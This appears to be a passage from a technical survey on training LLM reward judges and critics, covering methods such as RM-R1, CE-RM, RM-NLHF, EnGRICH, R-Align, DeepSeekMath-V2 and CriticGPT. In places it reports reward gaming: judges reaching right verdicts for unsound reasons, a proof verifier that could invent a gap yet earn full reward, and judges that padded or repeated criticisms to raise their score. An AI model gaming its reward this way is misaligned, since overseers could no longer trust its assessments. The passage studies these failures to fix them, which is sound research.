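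Most of the labels came from people, through public datasets such as HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. The researchers also generated extra safety examples and, for maths, sampled solutions and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Trained on the same data, a scalar model scored 86.4% on RewardBench, CLoud 87.6%, and the better version of Critic-RM 90.5%. More than half of Critic-RM's advantage over the scalar model came from the safety questions, where it scored 94.1% and the scalar model 83.8%.

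Yu and colleagues also report that a tenth of the labelled data was enough for Critic-RM to overtake the scalar model. They tried only one base model, but if the result holds for others, it matters more than the four points on RewardBench to a team that pays for labels.

The filter removes the pairs on which the model's judgment differs from the human label. Some of those labels are surely mistakes, and accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues left the filter out. Others may record a preference that the model hasn't yet learned, and the filter prevents the judge from being trained on them. Benchmark scores can fail to show this loss.

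### Rewarding right verdicts

In 2025, several teams began to train judges by reinforcement learning, treating the judge as if it were a policy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, state the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

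where $j$ is the whole judgment, reasons included. They optimise it with GRPO, so wrong judgments contribute to learning, as they do in DPO, and the samples always come from the current judge. The reward ignores the reasons, so a judge can earn it with unsound ones, which is why *EnGRICH* compares judges' reasons with human critiques.

RM-R1 first sorts each prompt into "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a rubric with weighted items and compares the answers against it. For maths and code, it solves the problem and then checks both answers against its own solution. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone didn't bring the model to its best performance, so they first trained it to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stronger models had seen the preference labels and wrote these judgments to justify them. The labels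 came from public datasets: a cleaned part of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, 8,000 pairs of code answers, and 10,000 maths pairs.

Chen and colleagues also compared several ways of training the 32-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentage accuracies on RewardBench and two other tests, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no reasons, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
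| Imitated reasons, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Imitated reasons, then supervised on all data | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Imitated reasons, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Training on about 9,000 pairs with reasons gave better results, on average, than training on the full dataset without them. Reinforcement learning then added another two points. These gains barely show on RewardBench, where all four models score within 2.4 points of one another. A team that checked only RewardBench would also have picked the best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which scored 95.1% there but only 70.9% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a judge can assess content without being swayed by style.

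DeepSeek-GRM, another judge from 2025, scores answers individually. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says that training encourages the judge to write principles suited to the question before it assesses the answer. In Chen and colleagues' table, reinforcement learning raised its scores modestly, from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB. Hu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% on PPE Correctness, while a CLoud model of the same size scored 62.4%.

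### Fixing the criteria before reading the answers

A judge that writes its criteria after reading each answer may reward one answer for being brief and the next for being thorough. The scores are then hard to compare, which is a serious problem when the judge scores a whole GRPO group. CE-RM, from January 2026, writes its criteria from the question alone and applies them to every answer.

Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max without training it. On RewardBench, where each question has two answers, accuracy was 90.0% when the model scored answers directly and 90.6% when it used the same written criteria for every answer. On RewardBench 2, with four answers per question, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 79.8%, and on RM-Bench, with six, it rose from 79.8% to 83.0%. About half of the gain on RM-Bench came from writing criteria, and the rest came from using the same criteria for every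 answer.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model that writes four sets of criteria for each question. Under each set, it scores the preferred and the rejected answer twice each, from 0 to 10. The only label is which answer is better, so the rewards come from comparing scores.

Suppose that under one set of criteria, two evaluations give the preferred answer 8 and 6.5, and two others give the rejected answer 7 and 5. The preferred answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria receive a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave 8 receives 1 because its score is higher than both of the rejected answer's scores, while the one that gave 6.5 receives 0.5 because its score is higher than only one of them. Evaluations of the rejected answer are rewarded for low scores, so the one that gave 5 receives 1 and the one that gave 7 receives 0.5. GRPO then computes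 advantages separately for the criteria, the evaluations of the preferred answer and the evaluations of the rejected answer.

The labels came from the same public Skywork collection that RM-R1 used. Hu and colleagues kept the pairs that the small model got wrong or was uncertain about, balanced the task types, and dropped pairs whose labels Qwen3-Max could not reliably reproduce. This left about 5,700 pairs for reinforcement learning. The filter is stricter than Critic-RM's but has the same weakness, because it keeps a pair only if a strong language model can reproduce its label.

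The original small model averaged 72.8% across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its average rose to 76.5% after it was trained to imitate about 2,200 examples from Qwen3-Max, and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When Hu and colleagues combined criteria from the imitation-only model with evaluations from the final model, the average was 80.0%. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore came from better evaluations, although Hu and colleagues emphasize the criteria.

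### Swapping the order and voting

A pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first. Mahan and colleagues instructed the judge in their prompts to avoid position bias, but such an instruction may not work. The usual safeguard is to run the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and average the two probabilities for the same answer. If the judge gives an answer 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%, a much weaker preference than 80%. Another option is to treat a pair as a tie, or discard it, when the preferred answer changes with the order. Single-answer judges avoid the problem because they never see two answers together.

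Voting reduces another source of error, the randomness in the reasons the model generates. Mahan and colleagues took the majority of 32 judgments instead of relying on one. For the final round of STaR-DPO, this raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.6% on UltraFeedback and from 79.2% to 82.6% on RewardBench. The version trained on UltraInteract gained more, rising from 85.6% to 90.2% on held-out pairs.

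When a judge outputs a number, its scores are averaged instead. For CLoud, Ankner and colleagues found that averaging over as many as 16 critiques helped only with reasoning problems, and by no more than 0.70 points. Even on those problems, the gain was consistent only for answers of one or two sentences. CE-RM benefited more. Averaging four scores raised its accuracy over five benchmarks from 77.4% to 80.2%. CE-RM scores in half-point steps, so ties are common and averaging breaks many of them, whereas CLoud's continuous scores seldom tie.

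Judging a pair again with the answers swapped doubles the compute per judgment, and taking 32 votes multiplies it by 32. During reinforcement learning, the judge may have to score millions of answers, so a team can probably run only a few votes per judgment.

### Replacing human preferences with synthetic ones

Several of these judges were trained on few or no human preferences. The table shows who or what picked the better answer for each judge. The RewardBench scores can't be used to rank the label sources, because the models differ in size and age. The scores are for single judgments, except STaR-DPO's, which is for a majority vote over 32 judgments.

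| Judge | Who or what picked the better answer | Who wrote the reasons | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO, 8B | AI (UltraFeedback) | the judge | 81.9% |
| CLoud, 70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B, then the judge | about 83% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | nobody: synthetic pairs | the judge | 88.3% |
| Critic-RM, 70B | mostly people, plus answer checks for maths | the judge | 90.5% |
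| RM-R1, 32B | existing public datasets | stronger models, then the judge | 91.4% |
| CE-RM, 4B | an existing public dataset | Qwen3-Max, then the judge | 89.0% |

An untrained judge is the cheapest substitute for a person, but Mahan and colleagues found that it can be less accurate than trained models. On UltraFeedback, it disagreed with the reference label on about a third of the pairs and was roughly 6 percentage points less accurate than trained models. On UltraInteract, it was 25 points less accurate than the scalar model. (The paper's abstract gives these gaps as 9% and 36%, which are relative differences.) Outside the training distribution, the order could reverse. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the untrained judge beat both the scalar model and the bare-verdict judge.

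Self-Taught Evaluators, a method from 2024, replaces the pairs as well as the labels. Its developers generated pairs of answers, knowing in advance which answer the judge should choose, and trained the judge on its own reasoning about them. Yu and colleagues list its RewardBench accuracy as 83.9% after the first round, 86.0% after the second, and 88.3% in the final version. The final score is higher than the 86.4% of their own scalar model, which was trained on mostly human labels, but lower than Critic-RM's 90.5%. The final version got 84.2% on the difficult chat questions, almost ten points more than the scalar model, but its accuracy on safety fell from 89.5% in the second round to 81.0%.

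CLoud has been trained on both synthetic and mostly human labels, which makes it the closest available comparison of the two on one design. The original 70-billion-parameter model, trained on labels from Llama-3.1-405B, scored about 83% on RewardBench. Yu and colleagues' version, trained on their mostly human data, scored 87.6%. Most of the improvement was on difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from about 58% to 75.6%. They also started from a newer model that could already follow instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

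RewardBench is an imperfect measure of agreement with people, because it mixes preferences about chat with questions of safety and correctness. Yu and colleagues also used two tests that record human preferences more directly: SHP, based on votes by Reddit users, and QA Feedback, based on annotators' choices between answers to questions. The scalar model scored 65.1% on SHP and 58.3% on QA Feedback, an untrained Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.3% and 59.2%, and Critic-RM's best results were 67.9% and 60.4%. Training on thousands of human labels therefore raised accuracy on these tests by at most a few points over the untrained judge, probably because the labels came from different people judging different kinds of questions.

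Synthetic labels are easiest to justify when an answer key or a test can be used to check which answer is better. For matters of taste, a team can start with labels from a language model, but it should collect human labels on its own prompts, either from its users or from experts. General-purpose preference data is already public, and a good language model can reproduce much of it without being trained as a judge.

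## Adding human critiques when a right verdict rests on wrong reasons

The reward that trained RM-R1 depends only on the verdict. Several recent methods also use human critiques to reward a judge for sound reasons.

### How often the reasons are wrong

A right answer is strong evidence of sound reasoning in maths but weak evidence when a judge chooses between two answers, because guessing then gives the right verdict half the time. If a judge sees the difference that matters in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 75% of pairs, and a third of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. If a model can solve half of a set of maths problems and guesses a whole number from 0 to 999 on the others, only about 0.1% of its right answers will be lucky guesses.

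*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published in January 2026, measured how often models gave a flawed critique when they picked the right answer. It used HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons whose annotators explained their choices in writing. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On the maths problems in MATH-500, models hardly ever reached a right answer through an invalid solution.

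A critique counts as flawed here if it doesn't agree closely enough with the human critique, so the rate depends on how a study compares the two. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on HelpSteer3 and found unsound reasons behind only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, less than half the other figure. Such rates are more useful for comparing judges within one study than as absolute measurements.

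Bad reasons matter most when a judge supplies the reward for a policy. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model. The two judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its right verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

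A made-up example in the same paper suggests how this could happen. Someone writes that they froze during a presentation, and the judge rightly picks a kind reply over a clinical one, but only because the kind reply has bullet points. A policy that learns from this judge may add bullet points instead of kindness. The experiment can't prove that explanation because it compares only two judges, which differ in more than their reasons.

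### Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewards a judge when its critique agrees with a human's. GPT-5 mini reads both critiques and picks out the core arguments, which are reasons strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human names a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts. Two arguments match if they make the same point for or against the same answer.

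The agreement score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match) and recall (the share of the person's arguments that the judge also made). Suppose the person gave two core arguments and the judge gave three, and one of them matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. RM-NLHF counts a critique as sound if its F1 is above 0.5, so this one fails. The reward for the whole judgment is

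$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda s & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is 1 for a sound critique and 0 for an unsound one, and $\lambda$ sets how much soundness is worth.

The researchers first rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could. After they switched to F1, a long training run produced a judge that kept repeating the same criticism. GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition first and gives a repetitive critique a score of zero.

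To check the matching, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's F1 scores matched these labels on 42 critiques and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 45. When the models had to assess a critique without seeing the human one, GPT-5 mini matched only 24 labels, which is about chance, and Gemini matched 36. Having a human critique therefore makes critiques much easier to grade. But if GPT-5 mini's 42 out of 49 is typical, about one soundness reward in seven is wrong.

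### What the extra reward changes

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of one pair. In three it picks the right answer for sound reasons, in two it picks the right answer for unsound reasons, and in three it picks the wrong answer. The table shows the GRPO advantages with and without an extra point for soundness ($\lambda = 1$).

| Judgment | Number | Reward for the verdict alone | Advantage | Reward with soundness | Advantage |
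|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | 3 | 1 | +0.77 | 2 | +1.15 |
| Right verdict, unsound reasons | 2 | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −1.15 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, its mean is 0.625 and its standard deviation about 0.48, so all five right verdicts get an advantage of +0.77. The update then makes the unsound reasons more likely by the same amount as the sound ones. With the extra point, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the two unsound judgments get an advantage of zero and are neither reinforced nor discouraged.

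That zero depends on the rest of the group. In a group with one sound judgment, two that reach the right verdict for unsound reasons and five that reach the wrong verdict, the two unsound judgments would each still get +0.71 because they score above the group's average. So the method still reinforces bad reasons when the judge gets most verdicts wrong. When all eight verdicts are right, only the soundness reward can separate good judgments from bad ones.

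### Predicting soundness where nobody wrote a critique

Most preference data has no human critiques, so RM-NLHF trains a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward as a single number from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM learns from pairs that have a human critique, where GPT-5 mini can compute the true reward, and then scores judgments of the other pairs. A judgment with the right verdict gets the reward MetaRM predicts, such as 1.6, but never less than 1. A judgment with the wrong verdict still gets 0.

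As the judge learns, its critiques change, and a frozen MetaRM becomes less accurate at scoring them. The method therefore updates MetaRM at every training step, before using it to score the pairs without human critiques. In one experiment, the researchers hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. The judge did about as well as when it had critiques for both halves. This was an easy test of transfer, since both halves came from the same dataset. A judge rewarded for soundness on one half and only for verdicts on the other did worse than one trained without the critiques, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals.

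In the main experiment of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 36,255 of about 164,000 pairs had human critiques. The paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks, but the seven scores average 63.4%. Without the soundness reward the average was 61.6%, so the reward added 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 in the paper's table. Rewarding sound critiques even when the verdict was wrong gave an average of 62.8%.

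Even that gain may not be reliable. *EnGRICH* reran RM-NLHF with other models and a smaller dataset. RM-NLHF beat verdict-only GRPO by 0.3 points on Qwen3-4B and lost to it by 0.2 points on Gemma3-12B.

### Turning critiques into checklists

MetaRM reduces a critique to one number, which doesn't show which point the judge missed. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, keeps the critique's individual points. It uses 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000, all from HelpSteer3, have human critiques.

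The first component, a rubric generator, takes the question and both answers and writes one to five specific claims that a good critique should make. It learned from example rubrics that a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote using material from the human critiques. The generator's input doesn't include the human critique or the preference label, so it can write rubrics for pairs that have no critique.

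A verifier then compares the judge's critique with the rubric. It labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect, again after training on examples from Qwen3.7-Max. If $m$ points are matched, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the score is

$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A made-up rubric for comparing the faulty odd-index function from earlier (answer A) with a correct one (answer B) has three points: A wrongly requires even numbers at even indices, A returns `False` for `[5, 1, 4, 3]`, and B tests only the odd indices. A judge's critique includes the first point, gives A's result for that list as `True`, and leaves out how B works. One point is matched, one is incorrect and one is missing, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does, so a critique that left out the list as well would have scored 2/4, or 0.5.

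The reward for a right verdict is 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, so this judgment gets 1.2 if it picks B. A wrong verdict gets 0, as in RM-NLHF.

The judge would learn nothing from a pair on which all eight of its verdicts were wrong, so EnGRICH picks one of the eight judgments at random and shows the judge its critique from that judgment, the rubric and the verifier's labels. The judge then writes one new judgment without being told which answer people preferred. If the new verdict is right, the new judgment replaces the old one. For example, a new judgment with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.4 gets a reward of 1.2, which brings the group's mean to 0.15. Its advantage is then +1.05, because EnGRICH doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The update treats the new judgment as if the judge had written it without the hints, so that the judge learns to do without them.

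A retry needs only the right verdict to succeed, which partly brings back the problem of right verdicts resting on wrong reasons. Retries happen only after a wrong verdict, so a judge could always succeed by just switching its choice. Its reasons affect only the half-point bonus.

The rubric generator also continues to train during this stage. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, its reward is higher when its rubric ranks the judge's critiques in the same order as the rubric derived from the human critique, with critiques that led to right verdicts always ranked above those that led to wrong ones. On the other 48,000 pairs, its reward is higher when critiques that led to right verdicts score higher than those that led to wrong ones. After training, the judge is used without the rubric generator.

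### Results and ablations

On Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH averaged 69.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for verdict-only GRPO on the same 60,000 pairs. On Gemma3-12B, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%. The table shows the Qwen3-4B results when the researchers removed parts of the method. The last column is the share of right verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose critiques disagreed with the human critique. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques using RM-NLHF's core-argument test.

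| Version of EnGRICH | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 28.1% |
| No guided retries | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| Only verdict rewards on the 48,000 pairs without critiques | 67.2% | 32.7% |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| Rubric generator frozen after its initial training | 66.2% | 33.9% |

In the last row, the judge scored just 0.3 points above verdict-only GRPO when its rubric generator had learned only from examples based on human critiques. Most of the gain came from training the generator further alongside the judge, with preference labels alone for four-fifths of the pairs.

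The benefits carried over to policies trained with the judges. The researchers used the Gemma3-12B judges to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. Its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the verdict-only judge but rose to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge. Its creative writing score rose from 15.2% to 19.2% with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4% with the EnGRICH judge.

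The critiques were also more useful for revising answers. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, each wrote eight answers to a question. The judge picked two and criticised them, and the model that wrote them was told to produce one final answer, changing only what the critique called for. On maths, code and open-ended questions, final answers improved most over direct answering when EnGRICH was the judge. Some of that improvement must come from picking the best two of eight answers, which even a judge that writes poor critiques can do well.

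*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* has a cleaner comparison, because the same judge chose the answers in every case and only the source of the critiques varied. Answers edited by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.2% on HumanEval+ with critiques from the RM-NLHF judge and 82.3% with critiques from a verdict-only judge, a difference of eight out of 164 programming problems. On MATH-500, the difference was 1.4 percentage points.

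### How much are the human critiques worth?

Training a model only to imitate human critiques is a poor use of them. In the *EnGRICH* experiments, supervised training on the 12,000 critiques lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 62.9% to 61.4% but raised Gemma3-12B's from 63.1% to 65.2%.

Human critiques work better when used as a reward. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) introduced RC-GRPO, which rewrites evaluations as lists of specific, evidenced points, drops vague remarks such as "needs improvement", and rewards the judge for points that match the human critique. It needs a human critique for every pair, so in the EnGRICH comparison it trained on only 12,000 pairs. It still averaged 65.9% on Qwen3-4B, the same as verdict-only GRPO with 60,000 pairs, and was 0.8 points behind on Gemma3-12B. This is not strong evidence for critiques, because the comparison didn't include verdict-only training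 on the same 12,000 pairs, and the other 48,000 labels may have added little.

In the most direct test, *EnGRICH* kept all 60,000 preference labels and varied the number of human critiques, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. It reports that more critiques consistently improved the judge's accuracy, its critiques and the generated rubrics, and that even a small number helped. The verifier barely improved, so an untrained model might work as the verifier.

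However, the test also varied how much help came from Qwen3.7-Max. With no human critiques, the rubric generator and verifier got no examples from the larger model either. Without a run in which Qwen3.7-Max writes the same number of rubrics from the answers and preference labels alone, a team can't tell how much of the benefit comes from people's reasons and how much from a strong model's examples of good rubrics.

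Even the best of these judges writes critiques that mostly make different points from human critiques. A stricter measure of agreement splits the judge's critique and the human's into single claims, gives partial credit for partial matches, and includes only pairs that all the compared judges got right. On this measure, EnGRICH's Qwen3-4B judge scored 18.2%, compared with 14.5% when trained without Keypoint-F1 in its reward. Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless, since two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons.

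### Letting a model write the reference reasons

R-Align, published in February 2026, needs far fewer human critiques. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for every training pair. For HelpSteer3, it merged three annotators' judgments into one explanation. For the other datasets, it was given only the label and explained why the preferred answer was better. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained to imitate explanations of this kind generalised poorly. R-Align instead uses the explanations only to check the reasons its judge writes.

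The checker is GPT-OSS-120B, because Gemini 3 Pro would cost too much to run on every training sample. It finds the decisive factors in the reference and looks for them in the judge's text. The judge earns 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons pass, and 0 otherwise. In the example of eight judgments, GRPO would turn these rewards into +1.29 for the three sound judgments and −0.77 for the other five, so a right verdict with bad reasons would fare no better than a wrong one. (R-Align itself uses PPO.)

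Lai and colleagues compared this with training the same model on verdicts alone. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align reached 76.3% accuracy and lowered that share to 29.2%. The harm from verdict-only training was less clear on the 8-billion-parameter model. Its unsound share fell slightly on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, but rose on two other benchmarks.

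Policies trained with R-Align judges also scored higher. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with R-Align averaged 61.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the verdict-only judge and 59.1% for the original Qwen3-14B. At 8 billion parameters, R-Align reached 59.7%, while the verdict-only judge produced a worse policy (57.6%) than a judge given no further training (58.1%).

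Across the judges in the study, a policy's average score correlated at 0.95 with how often its judge reached the right verdict for sound reasons on HelpSteer3, but at only 0.37 with how often the judge's verdict was right. This is a good reason to measure soundness, but the correlations come from only a handful of judges, some of which were trained on nearly the same measure.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the final judges against its own explanations. To check its grading, people assessed 53 critiques from HelpSteer3, and its decisions matched theirs with an F1 of 0.90. These people also worked from Gemini's explanations, so the check can't reveal a bad explanation. The risk of bad explanations is greatest on datasets that record only a label, where Gemini had to guess why people preferred an answer and could have made up a reason that nobody had.

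### Checking whether the reported faults exist

For mathematical proofs, a checker often doesn't need a reference critique, because it can look for the reported fault in the proof itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge, called a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a broadly correct one with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0.

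The team began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, and the verifier was first rewarded with $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's. There were only three possible scores, which are barely harder to guess than two. If an expert gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could invent a gap in the proof, also answer 0.5, and still get the full reward.

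The experts therefore did a second kind of labelling. They read the verifier's analyses and scored those as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the reported problems were real and justified the verifier's score. They didn't have to write model critiques of their own. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which assesses analyses the same way, and multiplied its score into the reward:

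$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The reward now falls to 0 if the meta-verifier detects an invented gap, even when the verifier scored the proof correctly. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

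GPT-5 mini did no better than chance when it assessed critiques without a human critique to compare them with. The meta-verifier had the advantage of being trained on expert scores for this task. It also checked alleged gaps in proofs, which are easier to confirm than claims that one reply is kinder than another.

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and experts took longer to label new proofs. The team first gave the experts several verifier analyses of each proof to review, then automated that review. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether to confirm each analysis that reports a problem. If it confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or drops them from the dataset.

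In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human annotation, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. The procedure still depended on a meta-verifier trained on the experts' scores, and mathematicians graded the final model's proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other competitions.

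## Training a critic from human critiques and edits

To train a critic from human feedback, people write critiques of a policy's answers, and the critic learns to imitate them by next-token prediction. People can also rank critiques that a model has written, or edit the answers so that a second model can learn to revise answers according to critiques. This usually takes more human work than training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, for which mathematicians scored the verifier's critiques but didn't have to write any.

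### A model that critiques its own summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to summarise a single aspect of a text, critique summaries and refine them. In one example, a story's king turns out to be a character in the game Minecraft. The first summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, a critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the refined summary corrects the setting.

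Labelers first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Labelers then marked whether the model's summaries had flaws, critiqued them and wrote improved versions. In a later round, they judged whether the model's critiques were helpful. The researchers trained the final model on all these tasks together, so it used the same knowledge to write summaries and to critique them.

The researchers then tested whether the critiques helped people. Labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary of a long text, and some of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults. For summaries written by the model, the share with at least one reported fault rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

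People might report more faults with the model's help only because they accept whatever it suggests. To check this, the researchers had labelers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The labelers who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help didn't noticeably lower the quality. The instructions told labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed, which probably left more for the model to add. Most of the extra faults reported with help were minor.

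### What a model can detect and what it says

A model that can tell that an answer is bad may still fail to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by sampling two summaries for the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model picked the summary it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person rated the severity of the valid faults, and the summary with the less serious fault was chosen.

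Selecting summaries by the model's own probabilities gave better results than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. The same was true of logic puzzles that involve finding true or false values to satisfy a formula. But the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a labeler's writing style and rely on how often that labeler makes mistakes. This could improve its predictions without giving it anything useful to write in a critique, so this gap doesn't prove that the model detects specific faults and leaves them out of its critiques.

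The critiques also helped the larger models refine their own summaries, but only when the system sampled several critiques and kept the one it scored as most helpful. Rewriting a summary eight times without a critique and keeping the best version may have worked even better. Small models gained almost nothing from either kind of refinement.

### CriticGPT: planting bugs and ranking critiques

A critic trained only to imitate its labelers is unlikely to write anything they wouldn't have written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic.

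Contractors began by adding bugs to Python code that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's illustration, a function creates $n$ separate lists:

```python
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

The contractor changes the line to this:

```python
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions return what looks like $n$ empty lists, but the second repeats a single list $n$ times, so adding an item to one adds it to all. The contractor writes a description of the bug and runs an existing critic three times. If the critic catches the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to make it harder to find.

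The same contractor then compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the planted bug. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it found that bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial complaints or invented a problem, and also rate it overall. A scalar reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trains the critic to write critiques that this model scores highly.

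The bug descriptions mainly make the rankings of critiques more reliable, since contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better and agreed more when they had a known bug to look for. CriticGPT never learns to imitate the descriptions. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse, although GPT-4 graded that comparison instead of people.

### People, the critic and both together

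McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and other contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

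A second test used real ChatGPT mistakes that an earlier rater had caught. It included a third group, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

| Who wrote the critique | How often raters preferred it to an unaided person's | Coverage of serious problems | Trifles and invented bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | lowest | fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | higher | most |
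| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | about the same as CriticGPT alone | in between |

People wrote better critiques with CriticGPT than without it, but raters liked these joint critiques no more than CriticGPT's own. People helped mostly by removing false complaints. They often deleted comments and rarely added any.

These contractors aren't the best reviewers available. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the models, and that the contractors wrote short reviews and sometimes didn't know the relevant Python library. The real mistakes are also easier for people to find, because a person had already found every one.

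The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

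An early version of the critic didn't significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair, without running either, and were given one critique of each. The researchers had sampled many programs to find pairs this hard, and they think a single critique may have used too little computation to match that sampling.

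### Catching more bugs or inventing fewer

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. CriticGPT lets its operators choose the balance without retraining. A search procedure repeatedly makes the critic quote another piece of the code and comment on it, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the one with the highest value of

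$$r + \lambda h$$

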